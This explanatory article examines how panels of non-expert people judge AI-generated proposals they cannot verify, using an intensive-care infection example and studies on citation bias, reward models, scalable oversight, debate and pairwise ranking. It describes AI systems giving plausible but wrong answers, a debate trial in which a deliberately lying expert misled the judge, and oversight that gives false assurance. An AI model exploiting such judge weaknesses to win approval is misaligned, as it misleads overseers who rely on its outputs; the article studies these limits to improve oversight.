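# Collective evaluation of AI-generated proposals by diverse human judges

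## What does it mean for a group to judge an AI proposal that nobody in it can check?

Collective evaluation of AI-generated proposals means having a group of people assess proposals written by an AI system and combining their opinions into one result. A proposal here is any text or plan put forward for adoption, such as a research idea, an answer, a fact-checking note or a policy statement. A judge is a person who evaluates a proposal, and an AI system that does the same job is an AI judge. The judges whose opinions are combined form a panel, and the single choice, score or ranking they produce is the verdict. Organisations use panels because AI systems write proposals far faster than anyone can test them, and because nobody on the panel could test many of these proposals even with enough time.

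### Two plans for an intensive care unit

Suppose a hospital wants fewer infections in its intensive care unit, especially from MRSA, a form of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists common antibiotics. An AI system writes two plans. Under Plan A, nurses test every patient for MRSA on arrival and isolate the carriers. Under Plan B, they skip the tests, wash every patient with the antiseptic chlorhexidine and put antibiotic ointment in their nose. Nine people without medical training have to choose between the plans. They cannot try out the plans themselves, because a fair comparison takes dozens of units and many months.

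Five steps lead from the hospital's request to its decision: generating the plans, presenting them, judging them, combining the judgements, and acting on the verdict. The first step limits the outcome, because the panel can only choose among the plans it receives. Those plans may also mislead the panel. Irving and Askell (2019) warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that advanced systems may give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to spot. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a system that learned from human ratings may have no standard of truth apart from what people rate highly.

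Presenting covers everything the hospital decides about what the judges see, including whether they get full plans or summaries, in which order, and with or without sources and objections. Irving and Askell suspected that people give worse answers to a bare "A or B?" than to the same question with an argument attached. They also saw how easily this step can fail when they ran an informal trial on a question from theoretical computer science. Two experts argued before a layperson, and one of them lied on purpose. The layperson believed the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next trial, they let the judge ask questions throughout.

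Each of the nine then says which plan is better, which is called a pairwise comparison. An aggregation rule combines the nine answers into one verdict. With two plans, a majority vote is enough, and here Plan A wins six to three. With forty plans, the hospital would need something like the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each proposal a strength and uses those strengths to calculate the chance that one proposal beats another.

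After the vote, the hospital can adopt Plan A everywhere, try it in one unit, or send it to specialists. The danger is that people will mistake the vote for a check that nobody made. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, notes that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot do the checking. Irving and Askell hoped that waiting and gathering more data would usually be a safe fallback. But while the hospital waits, patients go on catching infections under the old routine.

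### A fact, an outcome, or something people can accept

"Which plan is better?" can mean three different things, and the panel's organisers have to say which one they intend.

They may want to know a fact, such as whether a trial in intensive care units has found that washing everyone prevents more bloodstream infections than isolating carriers. That answer already exists, whether or not the nine know it. They may want a forecast, such as whether this unit will have fewer bloodstream infections next year under Plan B. Or they may want to know what the people affected can accept. Nurses have to do the washing, patients have to be washed or isolated, and either group may refuse a plan that works.

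Someone with access to the medical literature can already score the panel on the factual question, and the six who voted for Plan A would do badly. *Staphylococcal aureus outbreaks in neonatal intensive care units*, a medical review, describes a trial that assigned 74 adult intensive care units in 43 American hospitals to one of three strategies: isolating carriers, isolating and treating carriers, or treating everyone without tests. Treating everyone worked better than both alternatives and cut bloodstream infections by 44 percent.

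An outcome takes longer to score, but waiting can let non-experts check it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that only specialists can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anybody in the street will know on the day. The results of an infection plan are harder to judge. The same trial prevented one bloodstream infection for every 99 patients, according to *Patient Isolation Precautions*, so a single unit that treats a few hundred people a year would see only a handful fewer cases and could not tell whether the drop was due to chance. The hospital would also never see what the rejected plan would have done. The answer also changes with the ward. *Universal vs Targeted Chlorhexidine Bathing and Nasal Decolonization in Hospitalized Patients* (James, Stout and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later trial of the same practice outside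 intensive care, with more than 500,000 patients in 53 hospitals, found no significant effect on bloodstream infections overall, though a later subgroup analysis suggested a benefit for patients with catheters and similar devices. "Plan B works" is therefore too vague to score, and the question has to name the ward, the measure and the period before the judges answer.

Later events can't prove a judgment about acceptability wrong. If the nurses accept Plan A and reject Plan B, nothing that happens afterward can show that they were mistaken about what they accept. Critics can still ask whether the panel included the right people, whether they understood the plans, and whether they would say the same in a year, but these are objections to how the hospital asked. If nine outsiders predict how the nurses will vote, however, they are forecasting, and the actual vote can prove them wrong.

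Political theorists draw the same distinction. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, open with the old dispute over whether we want political outcomes to be right or fair. In work on AI the two are easier to confuse, because the usual question is simply which answer is "better". Irving and Askell saw this and did not try to separate them. For a system that learns to speak from such ratings, "better" statements would include "rain falls from clouds", "rain is good for plants" and "many people dislike rain". That may be tolerable for training a chatbot, but it is a real loss for the hospital, since a vote of six to three could mean that six people expect fewer infections under Plan A, or that six people would hate to have a stranger wash them.

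### What judges go by when they cannot check

Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track record. All five also apply to AI-written plans, though most are weaker there.

A layperson cannot assess many of the premises in an expert's argument, but can notice when one side answers every objection and the other leaves objections standing. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first side has greater expertise. He is much warier of quickness and polish, which a well-coached witness can have without knowing anything. The worry is greater with language models, because they produce fluent prose so easily.

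Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they copy one another. Suppose a source endorses 80 percent of the true claims it meets and 20 percent of the false ones. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four (0.8/0.2). A second, equally reliable source that investigated separately multiplies them by four again. But if the second source repeats whatever the first one says, it will endorse any claim the first has endorsed, whether or not the claim is true, so its endorsement multiplies the odds by one (1/1) and leaves them unchanged. Goldman proves the general case. Similarly, if a plan's twelve references all go back to one trial, they add no evidence beyond that trial.

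On interests, he cites a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The counterpart for an AI system is unclear. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating AI safety research, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and notes that we often have good evidence that a human colleague has made an honest effort. That evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so the evaluation depends more on the output, which our nine judges are worst placed to assess.

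Goldman thinks an expert's track record is probably the best guide a layperson has, because claims that only experts could assess at the time often become checkable later. The record helps only if somebody kept it and it covers the same kind of question.

Judges seem to rely on weaker cues than the ones they could reasonably use. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), an early study of a system that backed its answers with quotations, reported that raters often chose by an answer's structure rather than its content. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from ordinary users who compared two AI answers to their own questions, each with web sources. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. The researchers then had a language model check, for roughly 800 conversations, whether each cited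 page supported the claim next to it. Supporting citations were associated with higher preference (a coefficient of 0.285), and irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.273). These are correlations, and the checking was automated, but the similar coefficients suggest that users often did not read the sources.

Researchers seem to behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, with votes from 102 researchers who had access to the cited papers. A one-standard-deviation lead in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Expertise may make people less swayed by citations, but I would treat that as a guess, because the two studies also differ in their questions and in what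 they held constant. The hospital panel is more like the ordinary users than the researchers. Citations may also have a strong influence in medicine, since *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026) found that people ask for citations most often in medical text.

### Reliability and accuracy

If a second panel of nine similar people also picked Plan A, the hospital would feel reassured. The agreement would be evidence of reliability, which is how far the verdict would stay the same with other judges of the same kind. Accuracy is how often the verdict matches the fact or outcome it was meant to predict, and a panel can be highly reliable without being accurate at all.

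Let every judge, whichever plan is really better, choose the one with more citations 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of nine such judges picks the plan with more citations in 98 percent of cases, and two such panels agree with each other 96 percent of the time. Whether they are right depends entirely on whether citations go with quality:

| Pairs in which the plan with more citations is the better one | Two panels agree | The verdict is right |
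|---|---|---|
| 90 in 100 | 96% | 88% |
| 50 in 100 | 96% | 50% |
| 40 in 100 | 96% | 40% |

Nobody looking only at the votes could tell the three rows apart. Here the judges have a shared error, a common part of their mistakes that averaging does not remove.

The same caution applies to real agreement figures. To verify that their users were not voting at random, Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons again. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. This rules out random voting, but two people who each follow the same worthless cue four times in five would also agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The researchers say they do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one.

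When there is a right answer, low reliability shows that accuracy is limited. If two panels disagree on 30 out of 100 pairwise comparisons, one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 85 percent. Acceptability has no accuracy to measure, so reliability and the choice of judges are most of what one can examine.

### Where AI development rests on such judgements

Companies that build language models collect human comparisons in huge numbers, because they train on them. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs from a model. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score. The developers then adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In the standard form, the predicted chance that people prefer output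 1 to output 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two gives 88.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics, illustrates preference data with two models' answers to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and said the user should verify this with recent sources, and the person comparing them preferred the second. Anyone can look up the correct answer to that question, but the reward model learns in the same way from comparisons that the person could not check. Its scores then reflect whatever the person relied on, including length or footnotes.

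Reinforcement learning from human feedback began with tasks that people could judge by watching. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces it to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents for Atari games and simple robots from pairwise human preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT brought the method to language models at production scale in 2022, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Some later methods drop the separate reward model. Others replace some of the human comparisons with an AI system's critiques against written principles, which reduces human labour but makes the result depend on how good the principles are.

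Scalable oversight is the research problem of supervising work that exceeds the supervisors' capacity. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used it to mean making a limited amount of human oversight go far enough, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) meant supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The hospital panel has the second problem even with only two plans to read.

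Most proposed solutions change what the person has to judge. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the person judges the arguments. Other methods break a hard question into parts that a person can assess, or have the person judge each step of the reasoning rather than the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank such methods for AI agents in real use. Step-by-step checking does well in mathematics, where each step has a verifiable answer, but open-ended work often has no such steps. *Comprehension Audits* reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production.

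### The question Irving and Askell asked

The 2019 essay shifted attention from the machine to the judge. Irving worked on debate as a way of training AI systems, which depends on people recognising the better argument, and nobody knew whether they could. The essay lists reasons for doubt, including judges' biases, their lack of specialist knowledge, and questions that need more computation than a person can do. It also suggests, only as an intuition, that debate might improve the conclusions of strong judges and worsen those of weak ones, with a threshold somewhere between.

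AI systems at the time could not hold a serious argument in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed running the experiments with people in every role. They imagined real training might eventually need thousands to tens of thousands of participants, and asked whether teams would judge better than individuals. They noted that majority voting, the simplest option, can strengthen weakly good judgement but can equally make weakly bad judgement worse.

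Their most lasting point is about measurement. The panels that matter face questions with no other source of truth, so nobody can tell whether they got the answer right. If the answers were available, the AI system could be trained on them directly. They proposed testing judges on questions where the experimenters know the answer, the judges do not, and the wrong answer is plausible. The judges must also have something they can check, because arguing over a coin flip that only the debaters saw would be useless. Most experiments on human judges since then have used this design.

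A good score on questions with known answers is a reason to trust a panel on other subjects only if skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, which Irving and Askell listed as an open question. Nine people who are good at spotting false claims about history may or may not be good at judging infection plans.

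## How well can people tell in advance which proposal will work?

A hospital that wants a forecast needs to know whether any panel can give one. Testing this requires many proposals that have already been carried out, and judges who do not know the results. A panel that picks the better of two plans once may have been lucky. Such collections of proposals are rare because carrying out proposals is expensive. Most of the evidence comes from AI research, where a researcher can often try out a method in a few weeks. In other fields, researchers have often had to compare panels with expert opinion, which is only as good a standard as the experts' own ability to predict results.

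### Experts on forty-five pairs of research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that AI researchers had already compared in published papers. A pair might be two techniques for getting a chatbot to break its own rules, compared on how often each succeeds. The original researchers had run both methods on several benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score, and the method that won on more of them counted as better. This measure reflects a real but narrow outcome, since a method can win on benchmarks and still be unoriginal or too expensive to use.

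For the human test, Wen and colleagues drew 45 pairs of methods from research on language models, covering five topics such as reasoning and handling long texts. Each topic had its own five experts, 25 in all, and about two thirds of them had published on the topic they judged. The experts read descriptions of the two methods without the results, picked the one they expected to win and wrote down why. They took about nine minutes per pair. The final set contained 222 judgements, after excluding three by experts who had already read about both methods.

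The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Forty-five pairs leave a wide margin of error, however. The standard error of the score is √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45), or about 7.5 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 34 to 63 percent (own calculation). Expert majorities could therefore be somewhat worse than chance on such pairs, or good enough to be useful, but they are unlikely to reach 70 or 80 percent. They might have done better on the full collection, since Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs a challenging subset and their own AI system did much worse on it than on the full collection.

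Wen and colleagues also report 60.0 percent accuracy when they keep only the best expert on each topic. They chose these five experts by their scores on the same 45 pairs and present the result as a ceiling on human performance. It is low even for a ceiling. If five people each flipped coins on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of the five would get 6.2 right on average, or 69 percent (own calculation). The ceiling should be a little lower for experts who tend to agree with one another, because they have fewer separate chances of a lucky score, but 60 percent gives no sign that any of the 25 experts had a talent for the task.

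The AI system got 29 pairs right, or 64.4 percent, with a 95 percent range of 50 to 78. That is seven more pairs than the experts got right, which Wen and colleagues describe as a large margin. By a standard test, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level only if the experts got right at most one pair that the system got wrong. If the system's successes were unrelated to the experts', there would be about eight such pairs (own calculation). However, the system had to meet a stricter rule than the experts, who had to be right only once per pair. Because language models often change their answer when the two options swap places, Wen and colleagues asked the system about each pair in both orders and counted only answers that were right both times.

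### Why 75 percent agreement means so little here

On average, an expert's choice matched the majority of the five experts 75.1 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues liken this to the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, which they put at 75.8 percent in 2021. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, and that alone produces a lot of agreement that would not arise when comparing separate reviewers.

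The paper gives no chance level for the 75.1 percent, so the calculation here is the author's own. Let five people flip a coin each. There are 32 equally likely results:

| How the five split | Chance of this split | Share who match the majority | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2/32 | 100% | 6.25% |
| 4 to 1 | 10/32 | 80% | 25% |
| 3 to 2 | 20/32 | 60% | 37.5% |
| All splits | 32/32 | | 68.75% |

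Coin-flippers would match their own majority 68.75 percent of the time, so the experts were about six points above chance. The 75.1 percent figure also implies that two experts on the same topic picked the same method between 55 and 63 percent of the time, depending on the mix of unanimous and divided votes. Two coin-flippers would agree half the time.

Luck would still not easily explain six points, because the coin-flippers' average over 45 pairs has a standard error of less than two points. The experts therefore had something in common that did not help them find the winner, which looks like a mild case of shared error. Wen and colleagues found one likely source. In pairs where the more mathematically complex method had lost, the mathematics often misled the experts but not the AI system.

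### Models that learn from past results

The system is a version of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with a tool for searching the research literature. Before any special training, GPT-4.1 with the search tool got 51.9 percent right on the full collection of 1,585 pairs, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Wen and colleagues then trained it further on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners, and it reached 77 percent. Every test pair included at least one method from after June 2024, when the model's original training data ended, and the search tool could not find papers published after that date.

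A model could do well on such pairs by picking the newer method, because researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones. Wen and colleagues therefore measured the system's accuracy separately on pairs where the newer method had won and pairs where it had lost, and found similar results. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as favouring the more specialised method, and tested 289 of them. For 34 of these, the system's accuracy fell below 62 percent on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the wrong method. The system therefore probably relies on some surface features, though none they found could account for most of its success.

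They also tried the system on 33 unpublished ideas, asking whether each would beat an existing method. It was right on 21 of them, or 63.6 percent, with an uncertainty range of 47 to 80 percent. If the true figure is near 64 percent, the system would already be useful. Someone with 100 pairs of ideas and time to try only one from each pair would pick the better idea about 64 times, compared with about 50 by choosing at random.

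The same kind of training also worked on a much smaller model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which list the scores of competing methods on a benchmark, and again used real outcomes to determine the winners. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card, picked the winner in 77.1 percent of the test pairs. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, did so in 61.1 percent without special training.

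Mule and colleagues also required the right answer in both orders. A model that guesses independently each time passes that test 25 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5), which they took as the chance level. But a model that guesses once and keeps its answer when the order changes would pass 50 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues described untrained models that scored near 50 percent as no better than random guessing, which was probably too harsh.

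The trained models did worse outside language research. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, most of them scored between 41 and 49 percent, about the same as GPT-5. The change of subject may not be the only reason, because the pairs from other fields all came from papers published in 2024 or later, while the language pairs covered the same years as the training examples. Some of the language results may therefore have already been in the models' training data. On the pairs collected by Wen and colleagues, the best of the small models scored 67.5 percent.

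One of the trained models also gave poor reasons for its choices, such as calling one method more recent when neither description contained a date. A panel could not use such explanations to tell good predictions from bad ones. Mule and colleagues had no human judges. A later section compares AI judges with human panels more generally.

### The same ideas before and after the work

Funders and laboratories rate proposals one at a time more often than they choose between two methods. Two linked studies followed such ratings from proposal to finished project.

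Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 language researchers. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research idea for $300 and the chance of a bonus, 79 reviewed ideas, and some did both. The study compared the human ideas with those from an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics. The team removed near-duplicates, which left only about 5 percent of the AI's ideas, and the system ranked those. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style so that reviewers could not tell from the writing which were the AI's.

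In 298 reviews, experts rated the AI ideas significantly higher for novelty than the human ones. The AI ideas seemed slightly less feasible, though the study was too small to confirm this. Nobody had yet tried any of the ideas when the experts rated them.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, found out what happened when people did try them. They gave 43 researchers one idea each, chosen at random within a topic the researcher knew: 19 human ideas and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and then wrote a short paper. They could change details such as datasets, but not the core of the method. A panel of 58 reviewers, again without knowing whose ideas they were, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. These are the average scores for the same 43 ideas, out of 10:

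| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended up with higher scores on every measure, but that lead is much less certain. It is statistically significant on most measures if each review counts as a separate data point, but on none if each idea does. Counting by idea is safer because the four or five reviews of a project all depend on how that project turned out.

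There was little sign that the ideas that looked best beforehand also turned out best, which matters more than these averages to someone choosing among proposals. A correlation of 1 would mean that later scores rose exactly in step with earlier ones, and 0 would mean that there was no straight-line relation between them. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after the work was −0.09 for overall score and 0.17 for effectiveness. Among the human ideas, it was 0.16 and 0.02. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was −0.32, so those that had excited reviewers most beforehand tended to excite them less afterwards.

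None of these correlations differs reliably from zero, though. With only 24 ideas, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to do so, and the study could easily have missed a modest ability to predict which ideas would work. The earlier ratings were also noisy because they were based on little more than two reviews per idea, and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero even when reviewers have some ability to predict.

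The first reviewers missed some practical problems. One AI proposal called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained about this. Researchers dropped a human evaluation in this way from six of the 24 AI ideas and from none of the human ideas. Another AI proposal relied partly on a dataset that does not exist. But leaving out the six ideas hardly changed the fall in scores, so Si and colleagues looked for a further explanation in the reviewers' comments. Before the projects were carried out, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed and judged what it would be worth if it did. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." Afterwards, almost all reviewers discussed the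 results, and many also noticed weak comparisons or heavy computing requirements that the first reviewers had passed over.

The 2025 study judged ideas by review scores that reflect both results and opinion. The later reviewers saw the results, but they also scored excitement and novelty. The effectiveness score comes closest to measuring outcomes alone, because the review form ties it to performance against existing methods, with 3 meaning about the same and 5 meaning mixed results. Both kinds of idea averaged between 3 and 5. I suspect a judge who predicted "no clear improvement" for every proposal would have been right more often than not, but that prediction would not have helped anyone choose among them.

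All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and the AI system used a model from 2024. Newer models may write proposals that hold up better when carried out, or their proposals may only look better. The finding that applies most to the hospital is about promises that are much easier to write than to keep, such as extra staff for the daily washing in Plan B.

### Judges without special knowledge

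The nine people on the hospital's panel know less about infections than these reviewers knew about language models. Studies of judges like the panel members have used larger panels but weaker measures of success.

*The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared ideas from people and from GPT-4 for circular-economy businesses, which reuse materials instead of throwing them away. The comparison is dated, since it used GPT-4 as it was in 2023. The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through an online platform, screening for some interest in the subject and either work experience or a passing score on a short quiz. Each person rated 13 ideas from a pool of 54 human and 180 AI ideas. Human ideas scored a little higher for novelty (3.51 against 3.39) and AI ideas higher for value (3.52 against 3.35). When the researchers told GPT-4 to make each idea different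 from its previous ones, most of the difference in novelty disappeared.

This result on novelty is the opposite of what Si and colleagues found in 2024. It is hard to say why, because the subjects, the judges and the instructions to the AI all differed. Neither result shows which ideas would have worked. Nobody started the businesses, and the ideas were measured only by the judges' ratings.

Boussioux and colleagues paid judges an extra dollar for each idea whose overall quality they rated the same as the most common rating for that idea. The average bonus was $6.43, so judges matched the most common rating on about half of their 13 ideas. Such a bonus may keep judges attentive, but it pays them for guessing what others will say. It can raise reliability without raising accuracy, and a judge who knows something the others do not will lose money by using it. A separate problem is that judges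 of business ideas may disagree because they want different things.

In *Idea Evaluation for Solutions to Specialized Problems*, Gimpel, Laubacher and colleagues (2025) tested how well online workers and an AI model could reproduce juries' decisions about 104 proposals. The proposals came from four contests on Climate CoLab, an MIT website where people submit ideas for dealing with climate change. Juries of policymakers, scientists, investors and business people had already decided which proposals should reach the semi-finals. In 2020, 143 online workers, paid $3.60 for about 25 minutes' work, rated the same proposals. The researchers later had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rate each proposal 30 times. Gimpel and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the juries is not an objective measure of quality, and that it would be better to follow what became of the proposals.

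Their measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of two shares: how many of the jury's choices the judges also passed, and how many of its rejections they also rejected. Passing everything scores 50 percent, and that is what GPT-3.5 did in all four contests. The workers passed everything in the two most specialised contests, but did well in the least specialised one. Gimpel and colleagues then ignored the size of the scores and used only their order, passing as many of the top proposals as the jury had:

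| Contest, from least to most specialised | Workers, by score | Workers, by order | GPT-3.5, by score | GPT-3.5, by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes and behaviour | 79% | 77% | 50% | 80% |
| Adaptation to climate change | 56% | 66% | 50% | 74% |
| Land use | 50% | 54% | 50% | 69% |
| Energy supply | 50% | 69% | 50% | 76% |

With 26 proposals per contest, most of the differences between neighbouring figures could be due to chance. GPT-3.5's lead over the workers is not statistically significant. The workers' decline on specialised subjects is significant in a test that uses the scores, but not in one that uses only the order. The workers also reached 69 percent on energy supply, the most specialised subject, which fits badly with the idea that laypeople fail as soon as a topic becomes technical.

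The workers relied heavily on how well a proposal was presented. Each additional point for presentation, on a four-point scale, multiplied the odds that a worker would pass a proposal by 4.8, while a point for novelty, feasibility or impact multiplied them by about 1.7. In the energy contest, the figure for presentation was 11.5. Presentation also had the largest effect on the jury's decisions, multiplying the odds by 4.2, but the jury gave the other qualities much more weight than the workers did. Some of the agreement between workers and jury may therefore reflect a shared liking for well-presented proposals, and given the results of Wen and colleagues, we can't assume that the jury knew which proposals would work.

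The gain from using only the order is easier to trust because it does not depend on the jury being right. GPT-3.5 gave nearly every proposal about 3.5 out of 4, so any fixed pass mark below that let everything through. Small differences between its average scores still gave some information about the jury's preferences. The organisers had to decide how many proposals to pass, and they took that number from the jury. Asking the workers to rank six proposals directly, instead of inferring the order from their scores, brought no clear improvement. In the two contests where Gimpel and colleagues tried it, balanced accuracy was 49 and 62 percent.

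## How are pairwise choices turned into a ranking?

If the AI system writes forty plans instead of two, they form 780 pairs, too many for the judges to compare. The hospital then needs a method that builds a ranking from a sample of comparisons and estimates how wrong the ranking might be.

### Why ask for a comparison instead of a score

A judge who compares two plans doesn't need a scale, and any leniency cancels out because it applies to both plans. If the hospital asked for marks out of ten instead, one judge's six might be another's eight. Plan A could then score higher than Plan B only because a lenient judge read Plan A and a harsh one read Plan B.

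Researchers in education call this method comparative judgement and use it mainly to grade essays. Its supporters often say that people are naturally better at comparing than at scoring. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, found that supporters rarely offer evidence for this beyond a few standard citations. They often cite the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that all judgements are comparisons and that such judgements are "little better than ordinal", meaning that people can tell more from less but can hardly tell how much more. Laming thought people were better at comparing than at scoring, but not good at either.

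Some direct evidence favours comparison over categorisation. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), online workers judged students' short answers correctly 73 percent of the time when they sorted them into categories and 86 percent when they compared them. Agreement between workers, corrected for chance, is a more informative measure because guessing may succeed more often in one task than in the other. It was 0.66 for categorisation and 0.80 for comparison.

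Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, asked where such gains come from. They used 150 essays from an English exam for pupils of about 16. One group of examiners had compared the essays in pairs, and 17 other markers had each given every essay a mark. Benton and Gallacher took the pairs from the comparison study and replaced each judge's choice with a choice derived from one marker's marks, so that the essay with the higher mark "won". They then checked how well each method's results correlated with the same pupils' results in English literature:

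| Method | Examiners' time per essay | Correlation with literature results |
|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 minutes | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker's habits | 7 minutes | 0.58 |
| Two marks | 14 minutes | 0.62 |
| Two adjusted marks | 14 minutes | 0.65 |
| About 13 real comparisons | 23 minutes | 0.61 |
| About 13 comparisons derived from marks | 94 minutes | 0.65 |

With only 121 pupils, gaps of a few hundredths may be due to chance. Still, the derived comparisons did at least as well as the real ones, so putting two essays side by side had no visible benefit. The advantage over a single mark came from having more judges per essay and from statistics that remove differences in leniency between judges. Comparing two essays took only three and a half minutes, but each essay needed many comparisons.

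Comparisons therefore make most sense where judges have no common training in a scale, as on the hospital's panel, or where their scores bunch together, as AI judges' scores do. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), AI judges that scored academic papers directly gave marks 2.0 to 2.8 points too high, while methods based on comparisons were at most 0.7 too high. With a fixed pass mark, one direct method made the right decision on 42 percent of papers, whereas rejecting every paper would have been right for 60 percent. Yet its scores separated good papers from bad about as well as the comparisons did. Similarly, only the order of GPT-3.5's scores for the climate proposals was informative, not their level.

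Pairwise comparison also can't make up for a judge's lack of knowledge. Jones and Inglis (2023) defend the method in *The validity of comparative judgement* with evidence that its results usually agree with other measures of the same skill. In their own studies, however, people who had not studied mathematics since age 16 compared mathematical work unreliably, and their results correlated only modestly with those of research mathematicians.

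### From choices to strengths

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to turn comparisons into a scale. In his model, the impression a proposal makes varies from one viewing to the next, following a normal distribution around an average. The judge picks whichever proposal makes the better impression at that moment, so choices between two proposals are less consistent the closer their averages are. In the simplest version, Case 5, the impressions of all proposals vary independently and with the same standard deviation σ. The chance that A beats B is then Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√2)), where μ_A and μ_B are the averages and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kelly and colleagues point out that Thurstone recommended Case 5 only for "rather coarse scaling" and tried his method on things that people take in at a glance, such as handwriting, rather than on long texts.

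The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and Ernst Zermelo had anticipated in 1929, gives almost the same curve with easier arithmetic. Each proposal has a positive strength π, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

If A has three times B's strength, it wins three times in four. Most software works with the logarithm, λ = ln π, which turns the formula into

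P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λ_A − λ_B)).

This is the formula from reinforcement learning from human feedback, with λ in place of the reward model's score.

Nobody observes the strengths, so the hospital has to estimate them from the choices. For any set of strengths, the formula gives the probability of the results the panel actually produced, which statisticians call the likelihood. If c_ij is the number of times proposal i beat proposal j, and p_ij the chance of that according to the formula, the likelihood is the product of p_ij^c_ij over all i and j. Software looks for the strengths that make this product as large as possible. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, give the condition that these strengths have to meet. For every proposal, the actual number of wins must equal the number the formula predicts:

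w_i = Σ_j m_ij p_ij,

where w_i is the number of wins and m_ij the number of times i met j.

The formula uses only the differences between the λ's. Adding 5 to every λ leaves each predicted chance the same, so votes cannot determine the absolute level. By convention, analysts set one proposal's λ, or the average, to zero. For a similar reason, the comparisons have to link all the proposals. If the panel compares infection plans only with each other, and staffing plans only with each other, it learns nothing about how the two groups compare.

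If a proposal wins every comparison, its best-fitting strength is infinite. The usual remedy is to pull extreme records slightly towards the middle. With the default setting of one common program, ten wins out of ten count as 9.7.

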